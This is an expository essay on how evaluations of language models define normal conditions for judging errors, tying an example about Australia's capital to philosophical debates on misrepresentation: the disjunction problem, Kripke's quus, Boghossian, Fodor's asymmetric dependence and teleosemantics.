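# Specifying normal conditions for judging errors and misrepresentations by language models

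## What counts as an error, and why the conditions matter

Researchers evaluate language models by comparing their outputs with the outputs they should have given. To treat a wrong output as the model's error, an evaluator has to assume that conditions were normal, meaning that outputs produced under them show what the system can do, what it represents or what it believes. If a network fault cuts a reply in half, for example, the incomplete reply is poor evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. But evaluators often identify normal conditions by the very things they set out to measure. They see the model getting answers right, performing at its best or being candid, and conclude that the conditions must be suitable. Whether anyone can specify the conditions independently of such judgements is also an old problem in the philosophy of mind, where it arose from attempts to explain how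 a thought can be false.

Take a model that outputs the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is Canberra, so the sentence is false. Suppose that it turns up in four settings:

- (a) A user asks, plainly, what the capital of Australia is.
- (b) A user asks the model to play a quiz contestant who is hopeless at geography, and puts the question to the contestant.
- (c) A user pastes in a document which states, falsely, that the Australian government has moved to Sydney, and then asks the question.
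- (d) A user asks plainly, but the operator has misconfigured the server, which garbles the model's calculations. On a sound server the same model outputs "Canberra".

Most people would call (a) an error and blame the model. In (b) the user asked for the false sentence, and it might have been an error for the contestant to answer "Canberra". Whether (c) is the model's error depends on what the user wanted. If the user wanted a report of the document, the output is accurate and the error belongs to whoever wrote the document. If the user wanted a fact about Australia, the model relied on a bad source, and both are to blame. In (d) an engineer would probably blame the operator, but a customer might not accept that, having paid for a service that gave a wrong answer. Even the verdict on (a) is uncertain, because it rests on a single reply, and the model may output "Canberra" in nearly all other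 replies.

### The parts of an evaluation

In an evaluation, the question is what the evaluator wants answered, here the name of Australia's capital. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the question. The success condition is the rule for passing an output, for instance that it names Canberra and no other city as the capital. The score summarizes the results, usually as the share of questions passed. The background conditions are everything apart from the model and the question: the wording around the question, the tools and time available, the hardware and the sampling settings.

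A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate procedure, sampling, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Given the same prompt and settings, the same model could therefore output "Canberra" in 97 runs out of 100 and "Sydney" in the other three. A setting called temperature makes the rarer outcomes more or less frequent.

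The question and the output are the same in all four settings. Only the background conditions differ, with the prompt changed in (b) and (c) and the hardware in (d). An evaluator who looked only at the outputs would record four identical failures.

### Whose standard?

The sentence about Sydney is false by an outside standard in all four settings. English determines what it means, Australian law determines which city is the capital, and neither depends on how the model works. Misrepresentation is an error by the model's own standard, in which something in the model represents the world as being some way it is not. The first kind of error can occur without the second, as with the quiz contestant in (b), where the output is false but the model may represent Canberra as the capital throughout.

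Some things have no standard of their own by which they could be in error. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows the example of the Weather Rock, which hangs outside a club beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. If someone hoses down the rock, visitors who trust the sign will wrongly conclude that it is raining, but it would be odd to say that the rock has made a mistake. A thermometer is a harder case because someone made it to do a job. Müller asks whether it represents the temperature by itself or only for its makers. The same question arises for a language model, which people also made and whose outputs people read.

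Nor is the capacity for error an optional extra. If a state of a person or machine is the belief that today is sunny, then it has to be false on a day that is not sunny; a state that could never be false would not be that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that philosophers often treat this capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation. So anyone who holds that a model represents facts about Australia owes some account of what it would be for the model to get them wrong by its own lights. (One family of theories explains misrepresentation as a failure of function, on the pattern of a heart that does not pump.)

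Training does not obviously supply a single standard for error in language models, because it rewards several kinds of success. Developers begin with next-token prediction, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) lists among the training objectives behind current models. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in an existing text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual token more probable. If the text records somebody's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the successful prediction. Next, people rate or compare the model's replies, and further training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. Developers also train the model on problems that a program can check, such as sums with known results or code with tests, and reinforce the answers that pass. The statement that Sydney is the capital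 could therefore count as a success by one of these standards and a failure by another.

A benchmark that just counts false answers needs only the outside standard. An inner standard becomes necessary when someone concludes from the count that the model does not know the capital, that it believes the capital is Sydney, or that it knows the right answer and is lying.

### The horse and the cow at night

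The simplest proposal for what gives an inner state its own standard of correctness is that the state represents whatever causes it. Horses cause a certain state in an animal that sees them, so the state means "horse". Suppose that one night a cow at the far end of the field causes the same state. We would naturally say the animal has mistaken a cow for a horse. But on this proposal, the state's causes now include cows at night, so it means "horse or cow at night", and the animal was right.

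This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or". Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* uses the same two animals and draws one arrow from horse to "horse" and another from cow to "horse". Nothing about the arrows marks one of them as the mistake. Fodor (1984) made the problem famous in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* with an argument about correlations. Let R be the inner state, S the presence of a horse and T the presence of a cow at night. R sometimes occurs without S and sometimes without T, but never when both are absent. R therefore correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone, and if correlation fixes what R represents, R represents "S or T". The same reasoning applies to other errors, so that, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "all candidate errors are transformed into non-errors by their very occurrence".

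Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, makes two objections to the answer that horses set off the state reliably and cows hardly ever do. First, a cow is also a reliable cause if the conditions in which it sets off the state are described in enough detail (this cow, at that distance, in that light). Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse has a "mouse" state that shrews reliably cause, and is wrong each time.

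Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to machine learning. In their example, a horse triggers the activation that normally goes with dogs because of poor light or noise. They ask why that activation should represent a dog, and not a horse, or a dog under ideal conditions. They direct the point at researchers who compare the internal states of different models and infer from the similarities that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Such comparisons measure which inputs go with which states, and the disjunction problem shows that this kind of evidence alone is insufficient to determine what a state represents.

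The Sydney sentence has the same ambiguity. Suppose an internal state is active when a text concerns Canberra, Ottawa or Paris, and also when it concerns Sydney or Toronto. The state might represent capital cities and misfire on Sydney and Toronto, or it might represent "capital or best-known city" and never have misfired. The output can also be read either as a false answer about the seat of government or as a true answer about the most prominent city, from a model that has attached the wrong meaning to "capital". With a person, we would ask a further question, such as where the parliament sits. That helps with a model too, but its answer also needs interpreting.

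Philosophers have tried to distinguish the cause that fixes a representation's meaning from its other causes by appealing to normal conditions, to functions, and to the way some causes depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* finds no agreed solution and a recurring suspicion that the proposals assume the notion of meaning they were supposed to explain.

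### The circle

Evaluators of language models also appeal to normal conditions to solve this problem. If the animal's state means whatever causes it in daylight and at close range, then the state is again a mistake when a cow causes it at night. But the choice of daylight needs a justification. If the only reason is that in daylight the state occurs with horses and nothing else, then the choice already assumes that the state means "horse". And if the animal took a cow for a horse at noon, one could always conclude that noon was not normal, or that the state had meant something broader.

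For a language model the circle takes two lines:

1. An output is an error if it departs from what the model gives in normal conditions.
2. Conditions are normal if the model answers correctly in them.

Each line is plausible on its own. Line 1 fits the misconfigured server, where the model answers "Sydney" instead of the "Canberra" it gives on a properly working machine. Line 2 resembles how engineers check an installation by asking it questions they know the answers to. Together, the two lines imply that a model can't make an error in normal conditions. Write M(q, c) for the model's answer to question q in conditions c, and K(q) for the correct answer. Suppose c is normal and M(q, c) is an error. Because c is normal, M(q, c) = K(q) by line 2. Because M(q, c) is an error, by line 1 it differs from the model's answer in normal conditions, which is K(q) by line 2. So M(q, c) ≠ K(q), which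 is a contradiction.

Oddly, the result implies that the more thoroughly ignorant a model is, the less likely its wrong answers are to count as errors. If a model outputs "Sydney" under every prompt and on every server, no conditions are normal for that question, so there is no normal answer to depart from and the model has made no error.

Loosening line 2 does not help much. Suppose that conditions are normal when the model answers at least 95 of 100 questions correctly, and that in all such conditions it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. By line 1, "Sydney" is then not an error, and "Canberra" would be one if an unusual prompt produced it. An evaluator could drop line 1 and count any false answer as an error. The model could then make up to five errors in normal conditions, but finding that it scores at least 95 in them would only repeat the definition.

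Fodor reached a similar result about belief. If a state gets its content from what causes it when everything is working normally, then beliefs that arise normally "must be true", and only beliefs with abnormal causes can be false. He suggested that this might be easier to accept than it first appears. But it seems unacceptable for an evaluator, because most of the job is finding the mistakes a model makes in normal conditions.

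### Three kinds of circularity

The two lines above show definitional circularity. They define normal conditions as those in which the system is correct, so no error can occur in them. A tester makes this mistake by discarding every run in which the model got the capital wrong, reasoning that a properly working model would have known it, and then reporting that the remaining runs contain no errors.

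In evidential circularity, the definition of normal conditions is sound, but the evidence that the conditions are normal comes from the same judgements that the evaluation is meant to test. Suppose a tester defines normal conditions as those of everyday use, so that the model can still make errors under normal conditions. She has no records of everyday use, so she tries five prompts, keeps the one with the highest score because it seems to suit the model, and publishes that score as a measure of how the model performs for ordinary users. The measure may be accurate, but a high score is not evidence that the prompt resembles everyday use.

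Reductive circularity occurs when a theory meant to explain meaning or belief specifies normal conditions in terms that already presuppose meaning or belief. Fodor criticized a proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske that a symbol gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things set it off. A cow at night would also have set off the learner's "horse" symbol during the lessons if one had appeared, so the lessons tied the symbol to "horse or cow at night". A defender could reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner, but this reply relies on the teacher's intention to teach "horse", and an intention is itself a state with meaning. People who rate a language model's replies play the teacher's role, and a theory that appealed to what they meant to reward would face the same objection.

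Avoiding one of these circles does not avoid the others. The tester with five prompts avoided the definitional circle but not the evidential one. She could avoid that too by collecting records of real use before looking at any score. She might then define normal conditions as those in which the model has understood the question, and check its understanding with separate questions. That definition would be acceptable for many practical purposes, but useless as a theory of what understanding is, because it assumes the idea it is supposed to explain.

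Describing the conditions in purely physical terms doesn't guarantee that we avoid circularity either. A tester can specify a server, a temperature setting and an exact string of characters without mentioning truth or meaning, and still have picked them because they yielded "Canberra". Cummins makes a related complaint about theories of representation. A theorist can easily avoid semantic words by pointing to an occasion on which a cat did produce the "cat" state and adding "in conditions like those". Cummins compares this to explaining temperature by the amount of caloric in a thing, and then identifying caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That description picks something out but doesn't explain what caloric is.

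An evaluator may not need to resolve the reductive circle to measure how often a model gets capitals wrong, just as people used thermometers successfully before they had a correct theory of heat. But the conditions, and the evidence for them, must come from somewhere other than the model's score. Someone who claims that the model believes Sydney is the capital has less room to set the problem aside, because that claim is only as clear as the notion of belief behind it.

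## Ideal conditions in theories of meaning

Several philosophers have tried to explain what a belief is about by first specifying a set of favoured conditions. On their theories, a state means whatever causes it in those conditions, and errors occur when the conditions don't hold. The theories differ over what makes the conditions favoured.

### Tree rings

Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" did much to start this line of work. In it, Stampe argued against the view that a picture represents whatever it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a photograph of Judy, which looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera.

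Stampe's own example is a tree stump, whose rings represent the tree's age. A tree normally adds one ring a year, but in a drought it may not grow enough to add one, so a twelve-year-old tree can have eleven rings. Stampe wanted to call this a misrepresentation. Eleven rings take eleven years to form in normal weather, so they represent the tree as eleven years old, although it is twelve.

Fodor asks why the passing years should count as the cause and the weather as a background condition, when the number of rings in a tree depends on both. If we know how old a tree is, a missing ring is evidence of a drought, and one could say that this is what the rings represent. Fodor compares the rings to a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays fixed. It would be arbitrary to say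 that the coin really represents the air temperature and that his body heat causes errors. We do say something like this about thermometers, but only because we know what they are for. Fodor concludes that our intuitions about normal conditions are secure only for things that have a purpose, which is where theories based on function start.

Suppose we can settle which conditions are normal, and that the animal's state does mean "horse" in daylight. Fodor points out that this leaves open what the state means at night. It might mean "horse" in daylight and "horse or cow" at night. We know only that the state would have meant "horse" if it had occurred in daylight, and it does not follow that it means "horse" at night.

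Normal conditions also do not exclude every unwanted cause. Even in broad daylight, a horse causes the mental state by way of an image on the retina, so the state could just as well mean "horse-shaped image" as "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can trigger a person's "dog" state under entirely normal conditions, and we would not want the state to mean "dog or question about Fido".

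### Dretske's lessons

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske uses a learning period to explain error. He needed it because his theory is based on information, which he treats as a kind of dependable correlation, and a correlation can be better or worse but not false. In the passage that Fodor discusses, Dretske says that special care goes into making the signals strong and clear during the learning period. Afterwards, a poor signal can trigger the internal state formed during learning, and the subject then has a false belief.

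The objection is that a cow at night would also have set off the state during the lessons. Dretske might reply that no cow turned up, and that only what happened in the lessons matters. But Fodor points out that Dretske rejected this reply in another case. In that case, a planet has both water and XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves just like water, and someone there learns the word "water" entirely from samples of XYZ. Dretske held that when this person believes something is water, they believe it is either H₂O or XYZ, because H₂O would have set off the same state if they had encountered any. If samples the learner never encountered can affect what "water" means, then cows the learner never encountered can affect what "horse" means.

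Fodor has two lesser complaints. First, nothing clearly marks the end of the lessons, when a child stops practising a word and starts using it in earnest. Second, the theory applies only to what is learned. If an animal is born with an alarm state for snakes and a stick sets it off, the theory gives no sense in which the animal is mistaken.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz later revived part of the idea. As Artiga (2012) explains, Prinz requires that a concept vary with its object in a lawlike way and that the object be the concept's "incipient cause", roughly the thing that first led the person to form it. This excludes the cow, which came too late to be an incipient cause, and it relies on what happened rather than on what would have happened. But the first horse was also an animal and looked like a horse, so the incipient-cause condition alone doesn't rule out "animal" or "thing with a horse-like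 appearance". The lawlike condition rules out "animal", because the concept does not vary closely with animals in general. Whether it rules out "thing with a horse-like appearance" is less clear, since the concept varies with the appearance at least as closely as it varies with horses.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the problem for arithmetic, where bad light and distance don't come into it. Suppose that Ann has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has just changed her use of the plus sign. Perhaps in the past she used it to mean *quus*, which Kripke defines as follows:

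- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus agree on every sum that Ann has done. Both give 79 for 48 and 31, for instance. But plus gives 125 for 68 and 57, while quus gives 5. If Ann meant quus in the past, she should now answer 5 to be faithful to that meaning. The sceptic asks which fact about her shows that she meant plus.

Ann's past answers can't show which function she meant, because they fit both. In a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says that people only ever give themselves a finite number of examples. If Ann says she had in mind a general rule, such as "count the two heaps together", the sceptic asks what she meant by "count". The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what Ann meant. Kripke himself doesn't endorse this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes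 to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he presents Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck" him.

A natural reply is that Ann was disposed to answer 125 all along. She would have said 125 last week if anyone had asked her, just as sugar sitting in a bowl would dissolve if it were put in water. On the dispositional theory, she means by "+" whichever function gives the answers she would give.

Three of Kripke's objections to the theory matter here. First, Ann's dispositions are finite. If the numbers are long enough, she will give up or die before the questioner finishes reading them, but she can still mean addition, which applies to those numbers too. Second, she makes mistakes. Suppose she forgets to carry when she is tired, and answers 115. She is disposed to give that answer, so the theory has to treat it as part of what she means. Third, meaning plus implies that Ann *should* answer 125,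 whereas her dispositions determine only what she will answer. Boghossian notes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that a theory rules out error by definition if it equates the correct use of a word with the use a person is disposed to make of it.

The obvious repair is to count only the answers Ann would give under ideal conditions. Let A(x, y, c) be the answer she would give to "x + y" in conditions c. Under the revised theory, Ann means the function f by "+" if A(x, y, c) = f(x, y) for all x and y whenever c is ideal.

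What Ann means, according to this definition, depends on how we choose c. Being rested seems to belong in c because tired people make mistakes, but 115 is a mistake only if Ann means plus. If she means a different function, which adds the columns without ever carrying, then 115 is correct and she makes mistakes when she is rested, because she carries. Plus paired with rest therefore satisfies the definition, and so does the other function paired with tiredness. We prefer the first pair because we already think that Ann means plus.

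Long numbers raise the same difficulty. We might say that conditions are ideal when Ann has the means to carry out her intentions, such as a larger memory and a longer life. If she intends to add, she will then give the sum. But the theory was supposed to explain what makes her intention one to add rather than to compute some other function. If we leave out the intention, it is hard to say what she would do with a vastly larger brain. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* explains that she might go insane, or she might give correct sums up to some enormous number and different answers after that.

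### Gases and tortoises

According to Boghossian, Fodor replied that this last objection would also count against accepted science, because scientists rely on ideal conditions without knowing everything that would happen in them. The ideal gas laws describe gases that do not exist. Nobody can say everything that would be true of the world if there were such gases, but we know that their volume would vary inversely with the pressure on them. Likewise, we may know that Ann would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she lived long enough, without knowing what else would be true of her.

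Boghossian accepts the comparison up to a point, but warns that some idealizations are plainly illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give actual tortoises the ability to overtake hares. Since nobody has a systematic account of which idealizations are acceptable, he thinks Kripke needed to show that this one is unacceptable and did not do so.

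The comparison is less helpful with mistakes. A physicist can say what makes a gas ideal (its molecules take up no space and do not attract one another) without mentioning the law it obeys. A defender of dispositions would likewise have to describe Ann's ideal conditions without mentioning the function she computes in them. That description might include extra time and paper, but it could not include the condition that she makes no slips in carrying.

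Other replies require less of Ann. The philosopher Simon Blackburn suggested that her answer for very long numbers is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she already uses. This avoids the imaginary brain, but if she regularly forgets to carry, she would repeat that error too. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* proposes ignoring sums too long for her to grasp and taking her to mean the simplest function that fits her answers to the rest. Quus is presumably less simple than plus, so this may answer Kripke's sceptic, but it would not clearly exclude adding without carrying, which takes fewer steps than addition. One could also require Ann to give the sum often enough rather than always. That allows for occasional slips, but not for a mistake she makes nearly every time.

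### Magpies and currawongs

Boghossian thought Kripke had not shown that ideal conditions are impossible, and he tried to supply the missing argument. He argues that a dispositional theory has to pick out which of a person's dispositions to use a word fix the word's meaning. So it must describe a property, which he calls M, that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to use the word correctly. The description can't mention meaning or belief, or the theory would be reductively circular.

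One candidate for M is agreement with other people, which makes a disposition correct if the community shares it. Boghossian replies that communities make mistakes too. If one person mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, then 17,000 people just like him will do the same, and the theory implies that their word means "horse or cow". *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* defends a version in which experts have final authority, so biologists decide what counts as a horse. The drawback is that the biologists' settled verdict could not be wrong.

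The other candidate is that M-dispositions are the ones a person has in optimal conditions. In Boghossian's notation, a theory of this kind needs conditions O such that, for any person S and concept R:

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

If the conditions are optimal, S judges something to be R only if it is R. The conditions have to exclude error completely, or S would sometimes apply the word to the wrong things in them and the theory would give the word the wrong meaning.

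Boghossian has two arguments that no such conditions exist. The shorter one is that some matters don't depend on anyone's judgement. There may be conditions in which a person cannot be wrong about being in pain, but whether a table is square seems not to depend on what anyone would think under any conditions. Boghossian admits that this will not persuade people who doubt that such objective matters exist, and he relies more on the second argument.

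Neil sees a currawong, a large black and white Australian bird, and judges that it is a magpie. The light is good and his eyes are healthy. He makes the mistake because he believes that magpies look like that. He could also have made it because he believed that the only birds in the area were magpies, or because the Pope, whom he trusted on all subjects, had told him that this bird was one. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead a person to believe almost anything else, which philosophers call the holism of belief.

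The optimal conditions for "magpie" therefore have to exclude every set of beliefs that could lead someone to judge that something else is a magpie. There are endlessly many such sets, so nobody can list them. Even to exclude one, we would have to say in non-semantic terms what it is for Neil *not* to believe that all the local birds are magpies. For that, we would need to know which physical states amount to that belief. But a theory that told us this would already be the theory of meaning we were looking for, and we would not need the optimal conditions.

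Excluding all of Neil's background beliefs at once would avoid the list, but someone with no other beliefs probably couldn't think about magpies. A defender could make a more promising reply, that background beliefs don't affect everything in the mind. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to people who have measured them. Boghossian says only that other beliefs *typically* influence what we come to believe, and his argument has less force against a theory confined to early stages of vision. But such a theory would explain little about thoughts about magpies, and even less about thoughts about capital cities.

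Defenders can also appeal to laws that hold *ceteris paribus*, that is, other things being equal. Most laws outside basic physics seem to be of this kind. Botanists, for example, rely on the law that a tree grows one ring a year without listing everything that could go wrong. That people apply "magpie" to magpies may be a law in the same sense, and being unable to list every exception is not a fault in the defender's account. But it is equally a law that, other things being equal, people who believe that currawongs are magpies apply "magpie" to currawongs. The defender still has to explain why the first law gives the word its meaning and the second does not, and cannot do so by saying that the second describes a mistake.

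The philosopher Paul Horwich gives up the search for ideal conditions. According to *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, he agrees with Kripke and Boghossian that no one can spell out the ceteris paribus clause without circularity. He thinks the mistake was to demand that we be able to read off which things a word is true of from the facts that give it its meaning. A dispositional theory of meaning could be correct without meeting that demand. Even if this is right about meaning, it is little help to someone who hoped to use behaviour to find out what would count as an error.

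### Horses first, cows second

Fodor had relied on normal conditions himself, and in *Psychosemantics* (1987) he tried to do without them. His new idea was that a mistake depends on getting things right in a way that getting things right doesn't depend on the mistake. Cows at night set off the "horse" state only because horses do, whereas horses would set it off whether or not cows did. He called this asymmetric dependence. Using the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, and writing H for the state, we can say that H means "horse" if:

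1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, its doing so depends on the fact that horses cause H, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence in (2) holds at the time in question, and is not just a matter of which came first.

We can test this on the cow at night by supposing that each connection is broken in turn. If horses no longer caused H, cows at night wouldn't cause it either, because they did so only by being mistaken for horses. If cows at night no longer caused H, perhaps because the observer had a torch, horses would still cause it. So the connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, but not the other way round, and H means "horse". The theory also rules out the reading "horse or cow". The connection between H and "horse or cow" would break if cows stopped causing H, even if horses still caused it, but that connection couldn't survive if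 horses stopped causing H.

The third clause deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so first. Without this clause, we might have to say that salivating means "food".

Daylight plays no role in the theory. Mistaking a cow for a horse at noon is as much an error as doing so at midnight, because both mistakes depend on horses. Theories based on normal conditions could not easily allow for the error at noon.

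But the connection between horses and H can itself depend on another connection. Horses cause H through their appearance. Suppose for simplicity that there is just one horse-like appearance. If that appearance no longer caused H, horses wouldn't either. If horses changed their appearance, they would no longer cause H, but the old appearance still would. The connection with horses therefore depends on the connection with the appearance, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's test H means "horse-like appearance". The cow at night has that appearance, so H is correct after all. In reality, horses have many appearances, as well as sounds and smells. This removes the unwanted result, but there may then be no single connection on which all the others depend, in which case the theory assigns H no meaning.

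The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports other difficulties. If H consists in the firing of certain neurons, a surgeon could trigger it with an electrode whether or not horses caused H, which violates the second clause. Jade raises another problem because it is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. When nobody could tell them apart, anything that stopped one from causing the "jade" state would have stopped the other too. Each mineral's causing the state therefore depended on the other's causing it, so the state could not mean either one.

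The most serious objection concerns why the dependence should hold. The ordinary explanation is that cows at night cause H because people *mistake* them for horses, but this relies on the idea of error, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Fodor can treat the dependence as a basic fact, but then it is puzzling why a cow could set off some neurons only if horses could too. Boghossian treats the theory separately from those that rely on optimal conditions, but argues that it faces the same difficulties.

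### Which circles remain

Stampe's theory avoids definitional circularity, at least for trees, because he can define normal weather as a certain number of millimetres of rain, whether or not the rings match the tree's age. It can also avoid evidential circularity, since there are rainfall records. The rings still cannot be wrong in normal weather, but this follows from Stampe's definition of what they represent, not from his definition of normal weather. His difficulty is with reductive circularity, which he avoids as long as he can explain why the rings represent age and not drought without appealing to anyone's interests.

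An observer could establish when Dretske's lessons took place without judging whether the learner's answers were correct, so he too can avoid the definitional and evidential circles. He avoids the reductive circle only if he leaves the teacher's intentions out of his account, but then he cannot answer the objection about the cow.

Whether Ann's ideal conditions are circular depends on how we describe them. The circle is definitional if they are the conditions in which she gives the sum, and reductive if they are the conditions in which she can carry out her intentions. A plain list such as "rested, sober, and with plenty of paper" avoids both circles, and it also avoids the evidential one if we don't choose the items by looking at her answers. Boghossian would object that Ann can still make mistakes in those conditions, so they don't fix what she means. The list therefore fails as a theory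 of meaning, but someone who only wants to know how often Ann gets her sums wrong needs conditions in which she can make mistakes.

Asymmetric dependence avoids definitional circularity because it doesn't define normal conditions. Fodor also intended it to avoid reductive circularity, but his critics deny that it does. It offers less protection against evidential circularity. Nobody can stop horses from triggering a person's "horse" state to see whether cows would stop triggering it too, and we expect that they would mainly because we already regard applying "horse" to a cow as a mistake.

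## Functions, malfunction and selection history

Fodor suggested that our intuitions about normal conditions are secure only for things that have a purpose. If so, we might use a good account of purpose to determine which conditions are normal. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that take this approach. In these theories, what a state represents depends on the function of that state, or of the systems that produce and use it, and a misrepresentation is one kind of unfulfilled function. Most of them define a thing's function as what its ancestors did that explains why the thing exists now.

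### Pumping and thumping

On the historical view, which Neander (1991) defends for biology, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. A heart constantly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful. But only the pumping kept our ancestors alive long enough to have children with hearts of their own, so on this view pumping is a function of the heart and the noise is a side effect.

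The philosopher Ruth Millikan coined the term *proper function*, and she applies it to tools, words and customs as well as organs. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition, on which an item A has the proper function F if one of these conditions holds:

1. A is a copy of earlier items that performed F, partly because of the features A has copied from them, and A exists because they performed it.
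2. A is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and normally performs F by producing things like A.

A heart meets condition 1 because hearts are copied through genes. Condition 2 allows new things to have functions. A honey bee may direct others to a new patch of flowers with a dance that no bee has performed before, and the dance gets its function from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan (2021) adds in *Biofunctions* that the copied feature must have helped items that had it do better than items without it. Otherwise every stage in a cycle, such as evaporation or rain in the water cycle, would have the function of causing the next.

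A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestors pumped. Millikan thinks this is the main advantage of defining functions by history. Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function as what it contributes to an ability we want to explain in a larger system. Clouds, for example, have the function of producing rain in the water cycle. But a cloud that produces no rain is not defective, and under this definition a heart that cannot pump would lack the function of pumping.

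Cummins's notion also leaves the choice of conditions to us. Millikan gives the example of a washing machine designed to run on a level floor, on about 110 volts, with hot and cold water and moderately dirty clothes. If the motor fails but the floor shakes in the right way, the clothes may still come out clean. Nothing in the machine itself determines whether this counts as working or as a lucky accident. Millikan remarks that animals also come without instructions that would settle this question.

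### Amos the mouse

Amos runs away from cats, but not when he is under water, at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit or full of cyanide. We would say that he is disposed to run away in normal conditions. Millikan points out that we can't define these as the conditions in which he operates properly, because operating properly means operating in accordance with a purpose, and purpose is what we wanted to explain.

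Millikan concludes that normal conditions for a mouse are those that mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive. They can't be average conditions, because the average place in the universe is almost empty and close to absolute zero. Averaging only over places where mice are doesn't solve the problem. If someone sent every mouse but one into outer space, the remaining mouse's main disposition in normal conditions would be to explode. Normal conditions can't be the best conditions for a mouse either, because those would include a world without cats and a drug in its water that stopped it ageing.

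She capitalizes "Normal" when she uses it in this technical sense. Her 1984 book, quoted in Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines a Normal explanation as "a preponderant explanation for those historical cases where a proper function was performed". Normal conditions are the circumstances that such an explanation must mention. For the heart, the least detailed explanation mentions a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one would include the source of the impulses, and a complete one would have to include gravity.

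Normal conditions need not be common. A sperm cell's function is to fertilize an egg, and the presence of an egg is one of its Normal conditions, but nearly all sperm die without meeting one. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point with the vervet monkey's alarm call for eagles. Even if the monkeys called so readily that clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the calls, the call would still have the function of warning about eagles. A few true alarms can be enough to explain why the monkeys still call, because a false alarm only makes the troop glance at the sky needlessly, while a missed eagle may kill a monkey.

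We also need to decide how much selection history to count when determining a function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, but it would be odd to say they malfunction because the penguin can't fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers therefore count only recent selection. Normal conditions for a penguin's flippers would then include water, not the air in which its remote ancestors flew.

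### The frog and the pellet

To explain representation in terms of functions, Papineau distinguishes the system that produces a state from the system that uses it, which he and Millikan call the consumer. If the consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its function is to achieve some end E, then R represents whatever condition ensures that B leads to E. A vervet monkey that hears the eagle call looks up, which helps it survive if an eagle is overhead, so the call represents an eagle.

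The standard example is a frog that catches flies. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) gives an idealized version, in which a dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system responds with a state, X, which varies with the speck's position and speed. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue, and the frog catches and swallows the speck. The speck is an insect, so it feeds the frog and improves its chance of surviving and breeding. The mechanism helped the frog's ancestors in the same way.

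On Millikan's theory, the consumer of X is the mechanism that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. When X helped ancestral frogs get a meal, there was something edible where X sent the tongue. So X represents that there is frog food in that place.

Now suppose an experimenter flicks a small pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps it up. X occurred without food, so X was false. On Millikan's theory, X does not come to mean "food or pellet", because pellets never helped a frog to survive. X would still represent food even if the pond were next to a shooting range and pellets outnumbered insects by a hundred to one.

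A false state can also do some good, so truth is not the same as benefit on any one occasion. If the experimenter gives the frog a worm because it snapped at the pellet, the snapping has led to a meal. Papineau discusses a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream, believing that there is water in it, and finds a pool on the way. He argues that the monkey's thirst has achieved its end but its belief has not performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

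### Broken frogs and strange surroundings

A device may fail to perform its function because it is malformed or because the conditions that helped its ancestors are missing. In the second case, Millikan writes, devices fail "through no abnormality of their own". The table applies this distinction to the frog, using Millikan's view of what X represents. The frog's surroundings are Normal if the light is good and the passing speck is an insect.

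| | Normal surroundings | A pellet instead of an insect |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound mechanism** | X is true, and the frog eats. | X is false, but nothing in the frog is broken. This is misrepresentation without malfunction. |
| **Broken mechanism** | The insect is on the right and X sends the tongue to the left. X is false because of a malfunction. | X may be false for both reasons. But if the frog is blind, X may not occur, and the frog makes no mistake. |

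A malfunction need not produce a misrepresentation. A blind frog among insects will starve without misrepresenting anything. A blind frog among pellets avoids an error that a healthy frog would make, so a lack of errors is not always a sign of health.

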